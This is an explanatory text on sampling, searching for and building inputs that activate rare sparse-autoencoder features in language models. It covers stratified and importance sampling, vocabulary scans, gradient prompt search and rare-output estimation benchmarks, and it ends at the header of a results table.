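Suppose a corpus has 100 million documents, and 100,000 of them, or 0.1%, are saved emails. A feature fires on 2% of the emails and on nothing else, so it fires on 2 in every 100,000 documents. A random sample of 10,000 documents contains about ten emails and misses the feature 82% of the time. Drawing a stratified sample of the same size takes four steps.

1. Define the strata. Each document must belong to exactly one, and the researcher needs to know how many documents each contains. Here there are two: emails and everything else.
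2. Fix a minimum number of documents for each stratum. By the 3/p rule, 500 emails give a 95% chance of catching any feature that fires on at least 0.6% of emails. The other 9,500 documents come from everything else.
3. Run the sample and count, for each feature and each stratum, the documents on which the feature fires.
4. Weight the counts by the size of each stratum to get rates for the whole corpus.

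The chance that none of the 500 emails activates the feature is 0.98^500, or about 4 in 100,000. A random sample would need about 500,000 documents to have the same chance of missing the feature.

Dividing up the corpus produces this gain only when the emails are oversampled. With proportional allocation, where each stratum gets its natural share, the sample would contain exactly ten emails and still miss the feature 82% of the time.

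### Weighting the results back to the corpus

On average, the feature fires on ten of the 500 emails. Dividing ten by the 10,000 documents in the sample gives a rate of 1 in 1,000, fifty times the true rate. The correct estimate is

p̂ = Σ W_h · p̂_h

Here h stands for a stratum, and Σ means adding up over all strata. W_h is the stratum's share of the corpus, N_h/N, where N_h is the number of documents in the stratum and N the number in the corpus. The estimate p̂_h is the share of the n_h sampled documents from that stratum on which the feature fired. In the example,

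p̂ = 0.001 × 10/500 + 0.999 × 0/9,500 = 0.00002

which is the true rate of 2 in 100,000. Elliott, in *Introduction to Sampling and Weighting*, describes the same correction for single observations, each of which gets a weight equal to the inverse of its sampling probability. Each sampled email then represents 200 documents, and each of the other documents represents about 10,500. The ten emails with a firing represent 2,000 of the 100 million.

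The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible samples is the true rate. Zuev (2013), in *Lecture 19. Stratified Random Sampling*, also gives its variance, which for a yes-or-no outcome such as a firing is

Var(p̂) ≈ Σ W_h² · p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h

where p_h is the true rate in the stratum. The formula assumes that the sample takes only a small share of each stratum. Otherwise, each term shrinks by the factor 1 − (n_h − 1)/(N_h − 1), which reaches zero when the researcher runs the whole stratum. For the email feature, the standard error (the square root of the variance) is 0.6 in 100,000. For a random sample of 10,000 documents it is 4.5 in 100,000, more than twice the rate itself.

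Researchers don't know p_h, so they use the estimate p̂_h, which can make the result look too certain. The feature never fired on the 9,500 other documents, so that stratum adds nothing to the estimated variance. But if the feature fires on one in 10,000 non-email documents, a sample of this size would miss it 39% of the time, and the feature's true overall rate would be 12 in 100,000 instead of 2. The rule of three only limits the rate outside the emails to about 32 in 100,000, so the sample is much better at finding the feature in emails than at showing that it fires nowhere else.

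The weights also have to match the corpus. If emails made up only 0.05% of the documents, an estimate that used 0.1% would be twice the true rate. Published shares for the full Pile don't apply to the copy without its copyrighted parts. Because the rate here is per document, W_h must be a share of documents, not of tokens.

### Comparing strata

Counting firings by stratum also shows which kinds of input a feature fires on. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* subtracts the share of documents on which a feature fires in one dataset from the share in another. In a test on film descriptions, the feature with the largest difference for action films described action plots. *AudioSAE* (2026), a study of networks that process sound, measures firing rates separately for speech, music and other sounds. It assigns a feature to one of these types if the feature's rate there exceeds its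 rates on the other two by a set margin, and it calls a feature dead only if it never fires on any of the three.

Subtracting rates favours common features. A feature that fires on 30% of one stratum and 20% of another has a difference of ten percentage points, while the email feature has a difference of only two. Dividing the rates would help, but the email feature's rate outside emails is zero, so the ratio is undefined. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) avoids this by adding 0.01 to both rates before dividing. The email feature would then score 0.03/0.01 = 3, but a feature that fires on 0.1% of emails and nothing else would score 1.1, barely above the score of 1 for a feature with no preference. For rare features, it is better to compare the counts themselves, such as 10 out of 500 emails against 0 out of 9,500 other inputs.

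A feature that fires more often on one stratum doesn't necessarily represent what defines that stratum. The same paper ranked features by how much more often they fired on reasoning texts than on other texts. Of the top 100, 96 depended largely on particular tokens, and the other four also responded to something other than reasoning. With thousands of features and many strata, some differences in firing rate will also arise by chance.

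### How many documents should each stratum get?

The best allocation depends on what the researcher wants to know. To estimate one feature's rate as precisely as possible, the number of documents from each stratum should be proportional to

W_h × √(p_h(1 − p_h))

This method, called Neyman allocation, takes more documents from strata that are large or in which the outcome varies a lot. If the email feature fires only on emails, all 10,000 documents come from the email stratum, but that share falls quickly if the feature sometimes fires elsewhere.

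| Rate outside the emails | Share of firing documents that are emails | Best number of emails out of 10,000 | Variance relative to proportional allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1 million | 95% | 1,230 | 6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 67% | 420 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 17% | 140 | 86% |

The same pattern appears in surveys of people with rare illnesses or disabilities. Kalton and Anderson (1986) conclude in *Sampling Rare Populations* that oversampling a stratum is worthwhile only if the rare group is common in that stratum and a large part of the group belongs to it. In one of their examples, 5% of a population has a trait, and half of those people are in a stratum that contains 5% of the population. Half of the people in that stratum therefore have the trait, yet the best allocation only lowers the variance to 85% of its value under proportional allocation.

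Zuev (2013), in *Lecture 20-21. Neyman Allocation vs Proportional Allocation*, points out two practical drawbacks of Neyman allocation. It depends on variances that researchers usually don't know in advance, and when a survey measures several things, usually no single allocation is best for all of them. The second drawback applies to probe sets, which measure thousands of features at once. Proportional allocation is a safe alternative, since it is always at least as precise as simple random sampling if the sample is a small part of the corpus. For the email feature, however, it would lower the variance by only 2%.

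A researcher who just wants to make one suspected feature fire can ignore the size of the strata. The chance of a miss is about

e^(−Σ n_h · p_h)

so every document should come from the stratum where the feature's rate is highest. For the email feature, 149 emails are enough for a 95% chance of a firing, whether emails make up a tenth of the corpus or a millionth. If the researcher has three candidate strata and no reason to prefer one, 149 documents from each give at least the same chance, provided the feature fires on 2% of the documents in one of them.

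To find as many unknown features as possible, it makes sense to sample a minimum number of inputs from every stratum, then more from those that keep yielding new features. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) describes an algorithm for a similar problem, in which each draw comes from one of several sources and the goal is to find as many different items as possible. The algorithm uses the Good-Turing method to estimate how much remains undiscovered in each source. It then draws from the source with the highest upper confidence bound, because relying on the highest estimate alone is risky.

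Suppose we have sampled 500 source-code files and 20 chat logs. Of the features that fired on only one document in the entire sample, 150 fired on a code file and four on a chat log. The next code file should then reveal about 150/500 = 0.3 new features, and the next chat log about 4/20 = 0.2. The estimate for chat logs is less certain because four is a small count, and adding two standard errors to each estimate gives upper bounds of 0.35 for code and 0.4 for chat logs. The next document should therefore be a chat log. If chat logs reveal few new features, their bound will soon fall below that of code.

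The paper proves that the algorithm's shortfall relative to an ideal strategy grows only in proportion to the square root of the number of draws. This guarantee applies when each draw reveals one item, but a document can reveal many features at once, so the algorithm is better treated as a rule of thumb for probing.

### What oversampling costs

In the email example, oversampling loses little precision. It reduces the number of other documents from about 9,990 to 9,500, which raises the variance of estimates for features that fire only on those documents by about 5%.

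Stratified sampling can make estimates of a feature's overall firing rate much less precise when there are many strata. Suppose a corpus has 20 strata, one of which contains 98% of the documents, and a researcher samples 500 documents from each. For a feature that fires at the same rate everywhere, the weighted estimate is only as precise as one from about 520 random documents, because most of the corpus is in one stratum and only 500 documents come from it. If the researcher instead takes 100 documents from each small stratum and 8,100 from the large one, the total is still 10,000, but the estimate is as precise as one from about 8,400 random documents. However, a sample of 100 documents reliably finds only features that fire on at least 3% of a stratum, compared with 0.6% for a sample of 500.

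Stratified sampling also saves less when each firing takes a lot of work to follow up. Kalton and Anderson compare surveys in which a full interview costs as much as a screening question with surveys in which it costs ten times as much. In one case, a tenth of the population contains 80% of the rare group. The best allocation cuts the variance of an average over the rare group to 50% of its value under proportional allocation when the costs are equal, but only to 76% when interviews cost ten times as much. A similar problem arises if a person or a large language model has to study each document on which a feature fires, because finding those documents faster doesn't reduce the work of studying them.

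### Screening in two phases

For most rare features, no label marks the documents that will make them fire. *Methods for oversampling rare subpopulations in social surveys* (2009) calls the equivalent problem in surveys a major challenge, and says oversampling is fairly simple when the sampling list already shows who belongs to the rare group.

One solution is to screen a large sample with a quick test and use the slower measurement only on the most promising cases. Kalton and Anderson describe a survey of neurological disorders in a rural county that used a questionnaire to identify the people who should see a neurologist. With text, the quick test can be a pattern search. If the email feature responds to base64, a researcher can search the emails for long lines of letters and digits without spaces and run the matching ones through the network. If the search works well, a handful of emails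 may be enough to make the feature fire, compared with about 150 random ones.

Kalton and Anderson cite two rules from the statistician W. Edwards Deming for when screening first is worthwhile. The main measurement should cost at least six times as much as the screening, and preferably 40 times or more. A text search easily meets both thresholds because it needs far less computation than running a large language model. A small neural classifier that needs a tenth of the network's computation would meet only the lower threshold.

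Deming's other rule is that the share of false negatives, the rare cases that the screening misses, should be less than a quarter of the rare group's share of the whole population. False positives matter less, because they only waste some of the more demanding measurements. Suppose the search covers the whole corpus and finds 2,000 documents with base64, but one in 50,000 of the remaining documents also contains some. The search has then missed about 2,000 documents, as many as it found. If the missed strings are short ones inside ordinary articles, and a separate feature responds to those, the researcher would never see that feature fire.

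A looser criterion in the first phase reduces this risk. In a study of deafness in children, researchers used a lower threshold for hearing loss in the tests at home than in the later laboratory tests. A search for base64 could similarly accept runs of 20 characters instead of 60, but it would also flag more web addresses and file names.

Telephone surveys have also taken advantage of clumps. The interviewer calls one number from a block and continues with that block only if the person belongs to the rare group. A researcher building a probe set could treat websites the same way, running one page from each site and continuing with the site only if the feature fires. This works well for a feature that fires on nearly every page of a few sites, such as one for an unusual page template. But if a feature fires on only 2% of a site's pages, the researcher would drop the site 98% of the time. The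 examples also come from few sites, so the researcher may infer too narrow a meaning for the feature.

### Where do strata come from?

Source labels are the easiest strata to use when a corpus has them. If each of the Pile's 22 parts is a stratum, every stratified sample includes some of the Ubuntu chat logs, which a random sample of 1,000 documents usually misses.

If there are no labels, a first random sample can suggest some. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* looked for features that tend to fire on the same documents in a sample of 5,000 documents from the Pile. Features for questions and answers often fired together with features for software, and features for biographies often fired with features for category lists. The documents with the first pair resembled pages from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and those with the second resembled Wikipedia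 pages. Both are major sources of the Pile.

Source code can be stratified by file extension, which separates web markup from assembly language. A language classifier separates Russian from English and also gives low scores to pages without natural text, which filters usually delete but which deserve their own stratum. Stratifying by length ensures that the sample includes very long documents, and stratifying by average token length can pick out text in unusual formats.

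These criteria can be combined, but doing so multiplies the number of strata. Ten sources, five ranges of length and four language groups give 200 strata, so sampling at least 500 documents from each would require at least 100,000.

Researchers can also form the groups automatically. They represent each text as an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts, and use a clustering algorithm to group texts with similar embeddings. This method needs no labels and can find groups that nobody thought of. But texts that are similar overall can still differ in the property that makes a feature fire.

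*Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument formally. It matches each feature with the cluster in which the feature fires most often. A cluster counts as covered if the dataset contains at least one text from it, although the feature may not fire on any text in the dataset. For example, if the emails formed their own cluster, a single email would cover it, but there would be a 98% chance that the email feature didn't fire on that email. The proof shows that measuring coverage by cluster can give the wrong answer, but not how often it does. The error is also less of a problem when a researcher takes 500 texts from each cluster instead of one.

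In *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection*, Zhou, Hua and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection for common properties. They note that a selection of images can include the centre of every cluster and still represent properties such as colour or material poorly, because these properties do not correspond to the clusters.

### Choosing inputs by the features they activate

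Inputs can also be chosen directly by their features instead of by cluster. Li and colleagues measure coverage as the number of relevant features that fire on at least one text in a dataset, divided by the number that fire in a larger reference collection. They tested whether choosing texts by feature helps train a classifier for toxic messages. A language model wrote additional training texts, aimed either at clusters that the existing texts covered poorly or at autoencoder features. They scored the classifier by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 100 for a perfect classifier and would be about 7 for random guessing on their test set. The score was 39.0 without additional texts, 45.6 with texts for poorly covered clusters, 50.6 with texts for randomly chosen features, and 62.6 with texts for features that had not yet fired on the training data.

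This is good evidence that features were a better guide than clusters for that task, but it measures the quality of a classifier and not the number of rare features that a probe set would reveal. Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tail*, do count features. They selected 10% of a collection of 23,929 bird photographs by adding one image at a time, always the one that most increased

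Σ log(1 + total activation of feature c in the selected images)

where the sum runs over all features c. The logarithm rewards rare content. An image that adds an activation of 1 to a feature with a total of zero raises the sum by 0.69, but if the total is already 99, it adds only 0.01. The researchers also gave an image credit for features that were active in similar images, so that isolated oddities would not dominate.

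| Selection of 10% of the images | Features that fired |
|---|---|
| Random | 7,973 |
| K-Center, which spreads the selection across the embeddings | 8,215 |
| By features | 8,951 |

Selecting by features covered 12% more features than random selection, while K-Center covered only 3% more. Selecting by features was expected to lead because it is designed to raise almost exactly this count, but K-Center's small gain supports the argument that spreading out embeddings is a poor substitute for it. One feature responded to human hands and fired on only 160 of the 23,929 images. Random selection included 20 of these images, and selection by features included 60.

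Rarity alone was a poor guide for choosing training images. When Zhang and colleagues ranked images only by how rare their features were, the trained network's accuracy was 33.1%, compared with 35.6% for random selection and 42.9% for the full method. This matters less for finding features, because probe inputs aren't used for training. But ranking by rarity favours isolated images, and these could include some on which a feature fired by accident. Such images look like rare content but are little help in working out what the feature represents.

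These methods can't find a feature that is silent on every candidate input, because they only select from those candidates. A researcher also has to run every candidate through the network before choosing among them, and by then already knows which features fired. Li and colleagues' measure doesn't count a feature as missing if it never fires in the reference collection.

Selecting inputs by features is more useful for condensing a large search into a small, reusable probe set, for instance to test another version of the network. It might also work as a screening step, where the features of a small network guide the choice of inputs for a large one. Li and colleagues found some support for this. Training texts based on one language model's features also improved classifiers built on two other models, and one of those classifiers benefited more from the first model's features than from those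 of its own model.

### Content that fits no stratum

The main objection to stratified sampling is that strata reflect what the designer already suspects. The email feature was easy to find because someone had made emails a stratum. Suppose instead that the feature fires at the same overall rate, but only on a type of log file that nobody thought of, which falls under "everything else". The stratified sample would then miss it 83% of the time, only slightly more often than a random sample, because emails took up just 5% of the stratified sample. If special strata took up half of it, the chance of a miss would rise to 90%.

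A greater danger is overconfidence. If a feature never activates across 20 carefully chosen strata, a researcher may conclude that it is dead, even though it might activate on content that none of the strata was designed to cover.

A partial remedy is to draw some of the probe inputs at random from the whole corpus. Kalton and Anderson describe a study of deaf people in Washington in the 1960s that worked this way. The researchers compiled as complete a list as they could from schools, organisations and social agencies, and surveyed every eligible person on it. They also sampled one in 120 of the general population, to check how complete the list was and to represent deaf people missing from it.

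For a probe set of 10,000 documents, a researcher might draw 2,000 at random from the whole corpus, take 300 from each of 16 strata, and hold back the remaining 3,200. If a feature doesn't activate on any of the 2,000 random documents, the rule of three limits its rate in the corpus to 0.15%. That limit is weak, but it doesn't depend on how well the strata were chosen. The random documents also help check the labels. If several of them are emails that were labeled as part of another stratum, the weights are wrong. A document can enter the sample through either the random draw or its stratum, so its weight should be the inverse of its total chance of selection.

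The researcher can allocate the 3,200 reserved documents to strata that keep revealing new features, and can split those strata to find out where the features come from. Suppose source code still reveals 0.3 new features per file after 300 files, while most other strata have fallen below 0.05. Sampling separately by file extension might show that most of the new features fire on notebooks, which combine code with its results and often store images as base64. The researcher can then make notebooks a separate stratum, although nobody suspected them at the start. New features in the random sample can lead to new strata in the same way.

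Splitting a stratum because a feature fired there makes the feature's rate look too high, since the researcher has picked the group where it happened to fire most. A new random sample from that group, excluding the files that prompted the split, gives an unbiased estimate of the rate.

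## How can inputs be searched for or built to make one feature fire?

Random and stratified samples are used to study a whole dictionary of features at once, but a researcher who cares about a single feature can look for inputs likely to activate it. They can retrieve text that matches a guess about the feature, have a language model write such text, try every token in the vocabulary, or use a program to edit a prompt until the feature fires. These inputs can activate a feature that never fires on millions of random tokens. But they don't show how often the feature fires in ordinary text, and some of them look nothing like ordinary text.

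### Starting from a guess

Someone who suspects that a feature responds to base64 can search a corpus for base64 strings, either with a character pattern or with a retrieval program like the one Muhamed and colleagues used to collect physics text. The matches are natural text, but retrieval works only if the guess is right, the corpus contains such content, and the search compares texts by the property the feature responds to. A program that compares texts by meaning works well for a topic such as tourism but poorly for base64, because an encoded photograph and an encoded contract share a format but not a subject.

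If the corpus lacks the content, the researcher can use a language model to write sentences on almost any subject. For strict formats such as base64, a short script is safer, since a model's output may look right without being valid.

A feature's effect on the model's output can suggest inputs that might activate it, even if the feature has never fired. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to measure this effect without an input that activates the feature. One multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next tokens, which gives a list of tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. The other sets the feature to a high value while the model processes 32 random passages, and records which token scores change most.

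They tested these output-side descriptions and token lists on 1,850 features of Gemma 2 2B that looked dead in Neuronpedia's data. For each feature, a language model wrote 150 sentences based on the descriptions, and a program built 1,450 sequences by randomly combining the listed tokens. Among features from the residual stream, 62% activated on at least one of these inputs, compared with only 9.1% of features from the MLP layers, which process each token separately.

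Of the 576 revived features, 423 fired on an input of just two tokens: the marker that opens every text and one token from the list. The written sentences activated only 70, but the comparison favours the token sequences because there were almost ten times as many of them. A feature might also respond to many different tokens in the unusual position right after the opening marker, so it would help to know how many features the same number of random tokens would revive.

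Liu and colleagues compared the tokens a feature promotes with the inputs that activate it. The two had different but related meanings in 63.7% of cases and no clear connection in only 7.0%. Related meanings are often enough for a search. Features that respond to a position in the text are harder to search for, because no list of tokens describes them well.

The autoencoder's weights can indicate whether it is worth searching for an input that makes a silent feature fire. In some autoencoders, each feature's encoder and decoder directions are identical when training begins. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that the features whose two directions are still very similar after training are almost exactly the dead ones. A feature whose directions have moved apart has probably fired during training, so some input should make it fire again.

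### Trying every token

Liu and colleagues' 2026 study also tested a method that needs no initial guess about what activates the feature. They put each token of the vocabulary into a short template, ran all the resulting inputs through the network, and listed the tokens on which the feature fired. For Gemma 2 2B, the simplest template was the opening marker followed by one token, which gave 255,994 two-token inputs, excluding six special tokens. A language model acting as an agent, choosing its own next steps, then read the results and wrote a description of the feature. It could also request further scans with other words in front of the token.

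A corpus can miss tokens that activate a feature. For one feature in layer 18, the word "the" dominated the 45 examples on Neuronpedia. The scan found 22 tokens that activated the feature, none of which appeared in those examples. The strongest was "InThe", with a value of 40.25, followed by "inthe" and the Italian words "Nei", "Nella" and "Nel", which all mean "in the". The scan also found related forms in French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew.

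The scan also missed "the", which appears in the corpus examples but not among the 22 tokens. It apparently activates the feature only after certain other words, perhaps "in". The agent's most specific description, Italian prepositional articles, got a perfect score although it leaves out the English examples. It could do so because a language model writes the test prompts from the description. The test checks that the described content activates the feature and neighbouring content does not, but it cannot reveal other content that also activates it.

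A second feature in layer 18 did not activate on any of the 255,994 tokens. The agent then put "Despite" in front of 50,000 random tokens, and four of them activated the feature. When it tried the full vocabulary this way, 39 tokens did, including "soundness", "flawless", "manageable" and "reassurance". The feature seems to respond to something good mentioned as a concession, a pattern that four tokens might not have revealed.

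Testing a context with a random sample of the vocabulary still takes little compute. If 39 tokens activate a feature, a sample of about 19,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only three do, even a sample of 50,000 would miss all of them about half the time.

In the third case, from an earlier run with six templates, a feature in layer 6 responded to "endforeach", a PHP keyword that closes a loop. This token activated the feature most strongly in five templates and second most strongly in the sixth, but it did not appear in the feature's Neuronpedia examples. Liu and colleagues point out that such tokens may well occur in the underlying corpus, since a dashboard shows only some of the firings.

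### One feature or a hundred?

Whether scanning saves work depends on the number of features. Liu and colleagues counted the token positions the network processed while collecting evidence for 100 features. The first scan took 511,988 positions and served all features. The agent requested nothing more for 95 of them, but ran 29 further scans for the other five, with 8.27 million positions in total.

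The further scans add an average of about 83,000 positions per feature across all 100 features. Interpreting one feature therefore takes about 595,000 positions on average, 87.4% fewer than the 4.72 million in Neuronpedia's corpus pass. Interpreting all 100 takes 8.79 million, 86.2% more than the corpus pass. At these averages, the corpus pass takes fewer positions when interpreting about 51 or more features.

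The reversal occurs partly because the researchers recorded each further scan only for the feature that had prompted it, although the same run could have provided evidence about the other 99. The count also leaves out the agent, a much larger model that used about 758,000 tokens per feature in the paper's main comparison.

Scanning also led to slightly worse descriptions. The input score is the harmonic mean of the share of matching prompts that activate the feature and the share of neighbouring prompts that do not, so it is low if either share is low.

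| Starting evidence | Stage | Matching prompts that fired | Neighbouring prompts that stayed silent | Input score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus examples | First description | 83.8% | 80.4% | 82.1% |
| Corpus examples | Final description | 91.6% | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| Vocabulary scan | First description | 68.2% | 77.8% | 72.7% |
| Vocabulary scan | Final description | 84.8% | 92.6% | 88.5% |

Refinement helped the scan-based descriptions more, but they still scored 2.9 points lower afterward. The whole shortfall was in the matching prompts. Descriptions based on isolated tokens more often name content that does not activate the feature in a full sentence.

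### What short templates cannot reach

A scan works only if one token in a short context is enough to make the feature fire. It could miss the DNA feature, which sometimes starts firing only after several tokens. A feature for a repeated table row, a reply late in a chat or the second half of a long base64 string needs even more preceding text. When Tian and colleagues shortened their examples, they found that many features seem to depend on context to some degree.

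Longer templates don't solve this, because the number of combinations grows too quickly. Trying every pair of tokens after the opening marker would take about 66 billion inputs, or 197 billion token positions, more than 40,000 times as many as in the Neuronpedia corpus pass. So someone has to guess the context, as the agent did with "Despite".

A vocabulary scan would find less in an autoencoder designed to need fewer features for individual tokens. *Tokenized SAEs* presents such a design, and in a comparison with an ordinary autoencoder, far fewer of its features closely matched any single-token input.

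### Searching by gradient

A gradient search needs neither a guess nor a template. The gradient measures how a small change in the input would change the feature's value, and it gives a rough estimate of what would happen if another token replaced the one at a given position. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, use it to find a prompt t that maximises

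f(t) − λ · H(t)

Here f(t) is the value of the chosen neuron or direction. H(t) is the prompt's cross-entropy, the average of −ln(p) over its tokens, where p is the probability a language model assigns to a token given the ones before it. H(t) is low for fluent text and high for gibberish. The weight λ sets how much fluency counts.

1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens.
2. For each position in each prompt, use the gradient to shortlist 512 replacement tokens.
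3. Make 32 variants of each prompt by replacing one token at a time, and run all 256 variants through the network.
4. Keep the best variant for each of eight values of λ, and return to step 2.

After 300 rounds, the search has produced prompts that range from fairly fluent to barely readable. One search processes about 920,000 tokens in the variants alone. It took about 200 seconds on one graphics processor for a model with 12 billion parameters, so repeating it for each feature in a dictionary of 16,384 would take about 38 days.

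For a neuron that responds to phrases such as "for example", the search found triggers that a corpus rarely contains, including the misspelling "exmaple" and redundant phrases such as "i.e. for example". Some activated the neuron more strongly than any example from 500 million tokens of the Pile. But the results depended heavily on the starting point. Across 60 searches for this neuron, the highest activation found ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, and among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5 it ranged from 0 to 8.6. A single failed search is therefore weak evidence that no suitable input exists.

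Searches get stuck because they change one token at a time. If an important word spans two tokens, replacing either one alone makes the prompt less fluent and may not raise the activation, so the search never replaces both. Thompson and colleagues restart from a single prompt every 30 rounds, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

They tested neurons, output tokens and random directions, but no autoencoder features. Silent features are harder to search for because, as long as ReLU turns the encoder's sum into zero, small changes to the prompt don't affect the feature's value and the gradient is zero. The search therefore has to maximise the sum before ReLU is applied. If one prompt gives a sum of −2 and another gives −1.5, the feature is silent on both, but the second is closer to making it fire.

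*ContextBench* (2025) offers a benchmark for methods that alter a text to make a chosen feature fire while keeping the text fluent. It notes that Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the method Thompson and colleagues extended, can bring out otherwise dormant behaviour but does nothing to keep the text fluent.

### Checking against natural text

A constructed input that activates a feature may be text that nobody will write. It proves that the feature is not dead, but a description based on that input could be wrong about ordinary use. Thompson and colleagues warn that the strongest prompts may not be representative.

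Large searches also find unrelated tokens that fire the feature weakly by chance. If each unrelated token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so, a scan of 255,994 tokens will produce two or three such firings. *Tokenized SAEs* recommends a minimum threshold, because a small value means that the activations barely resemble what the encoder detects. The values of features known to work, such as the 23 to 32 for "endforeach", give some idea of where to set it.

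Testing inputs for fluency can discard the content a researcher is looking for. In the Pile, stretches of 12 tokens have an average cross-entropy of 3.7 nats per token with a standard deviation of 1.1, and Thompson and colleagues consider anything below 6 normal. Each random base64 character carries ln(64), or about 4.2 nats. If the tokenizer puts two characters in each token, base64 has a cross-entropy of about 8.3 and fails the test, although it is common in real emails.

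Searching natural text is more reliable than using a constructed prompt alone. Once a constructed prompt makes the feature fire, the researcher replaces its tokens one at a time to find which ones are necessary, then searches a large corpus for passages containing that combination and runs them through the network. If the feature fires on these passages, they are better examples than the prompt. If it doesn't, the unusual text around those tokens in the prompt must have contributed to the firing.

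A search that finds no matches shows only that the combination is rare or absent in that corpus. Users may still enter it, either through typos or by deliberately writing strange prompts to get around a model's safeguards. A feature that fires on "exmaple" may therefore matter when people use the model, even if a carefully edited corpus never contains the word.

### Recovering a rate after a search

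A deliberate search finds firings far more often than they occur, but researchers can correct for this if they know how much more likely the search made each input. The method is called importance sampling. Let p(x) be the probability of input x in the original distribution and q(x) its probability under the search. For n inputs drawn from q, the estimated rate is

rate ≈ (1/n) Σ [p(x)/q(x)] · fired(x)

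where fired(x) is 1 if the feature fires on x and 0 otherwise. An input that the search made a thousand times more likely counts as a thousandth of a firing.

Suppose every input has three tokens, each of which is a digit with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. A feature fires only if all three are digits, which happens once in a million inputs. A researcher who suspects this raises the probability of a digit to 50%. One input in eight now activates the feature, and each of these firings has a weight of (0.01/0.5)³, or 8 in a million. A sample of 1,000 inputs contains about 125 firings, so the estimate is

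125 × 0.000008 / 1,000 = 0.000001

which is correct. Its standard error is about 8% of the rate. Random sampling would need about 143 million inputs to be as precise.

The correction fails if the search undersamples another kind of input that activates the feature. Suppose the feature also fires on three brackets in a row, and brackets are as common as digits, so the true rate is two in a million. The search has made brackets about half as common as before, so a sample of 1,000 inputs has roughly a 1 in 8,000 chance of containing three in a row. Nearly every sample will therefore give an estimate of about one in a million, half the true rate, with a small standard error that makes it look reliable. In the rare sample that does contain three brackets in a row, that input has a weight of almost 8 and pushes the estimate to nearly 4,000 times the true rate. The estimator is unbiased because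 these errors cancel out over all possible samples, but that doesn't make an estimate from a single sample reliable.

The method also requires q(x), the probability of selecting input x. This probability is unknown for a prompt that a person wrote or a gradient search produced, so the feature's firing on that prompt cannot be weighted. Retrieval by pattern is easier to correct for because the pattern divides the corpus into matching and non-matching documents, and a random sample from each group can be weighted as a stratified sample.

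### Splitting a rare event into commoner ones

Multilevel splitting estimates a rare rate without a good guess about what causes the event. It needs a score that rises as an input gets closer to causing it. For a feature, this could be the encoder's sum before ReLU. If L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K are rising levels of the score s, and L_K is the firing threshold, then

P(s > L_K) = P(s > L₁) × P(s > L₂ given s > L₁) × … × P(s > L_K given s > L_{K−1})

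An event with a probability of one in a million can be split into six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. The researcher starts with 1,000 random inputs and sets the first level so that the best 100 exceed it, perhaps at −12. The researcher copies those 100 to bring the population back to 1,000, then makes many small random changes to each copy, rejecting any that would take it below −12. A further acceptance rule keeps the copies typical of the original distribution above that level. The best 100 of the new population set the next level, perhaps −9, and so on until the level reaches zero. Multiplying the shares of inputs that exceeded each of the six levels gives the rate.

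Each step needs only enough inputs to estimate a probability of one in ten, whereas random sampling would need three million inputs for a 95% chance of the feature firing at least once. The saving depends on the score rising as inputs get closer to making the feature fire. If a feature's sum stays near −12 on everything except one exact string, selecting the highest-scoring inputs doesn't move the population toward that string.

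### Tests on rare outputs of small models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, introduced the problem of low-probability estimation for language models. They studied output tokens rather than features, asking how often a given token gets the highest output score when a model processes random inputs. They used models with one, two or four layers and eight kinds of input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or English words, with every token drawn independently.

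The reference probabilities came from running 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and each kind of input. The 256 target tokens were chosen to have probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method had a budget of about 65,500 model calls, too few for random sampling to work.

Two of their methods use importance sampling. The simpler one makes a token more likely at a given position if the gradient suggests that it raises the target's score:

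q(token) ∝ p(token) · e^(s/T)

Here s is the token's average effect on the score, and T is a temperature that controls how strongly the search favours helpful tokens. With T = 1, a token with an effect of 3 becomes about 20 times as likely as one with no effect. This method treats each position separately. The other method walks randomly from one input to the next, changing one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that only work together. The simpler method did better on the smaller models, and the random walk did better on the larger ones.

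A third method works without searching for inputs. It records the activations for random inputs, splits each into two uncorrelated parts, and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. This turns 65,536 recorded activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many of those would produce the target token. Wu and Hilton found that it did better than random sampling but worse than both importance sampling methods. They still see promise in such methods because a search can fail even when the rate is easy to estimate. For example, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output of the cryptographic function SHA-256, but treating its outputs as random gives a good estimate of how often each one occurs.

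Parulekar and Liu ranked the methods differently on the same benchmark in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026). Both importance sampling methods often found no input that produced the rarest tokens, so they estimated the probability as zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which removed the zeros. In practice nobody knows the true probabilities, so Parulekar and Liu scored the unadjusted estimates. They also fixed an error in the published code for the recombination method, which improved its results.

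Another method, splitting, changes activations instead of text, because it is easier to make small changes to activations. In each round it keeps about 40% of a population of 2,000 activations, so reaching a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 rounds.

The best method depends on which errors matter. Wu and Hilton's measure of error is

r − ln(r) − 1

where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. An estimate ten times too high costs 1.4, and one ten times too low costs 6.7. For errors of a factor of 1,000, the costs are 5.9 and 992. An estimate of zero costs infinitely much, so Parulekar and Liu use a family of measures that stay finite at zero and let the user choose how much worse underestimates should be. The table shows the average errors under two settings. Lower is better, and the two halves have different scales.

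| Method | Equal costs: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | Underestimates cost more: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
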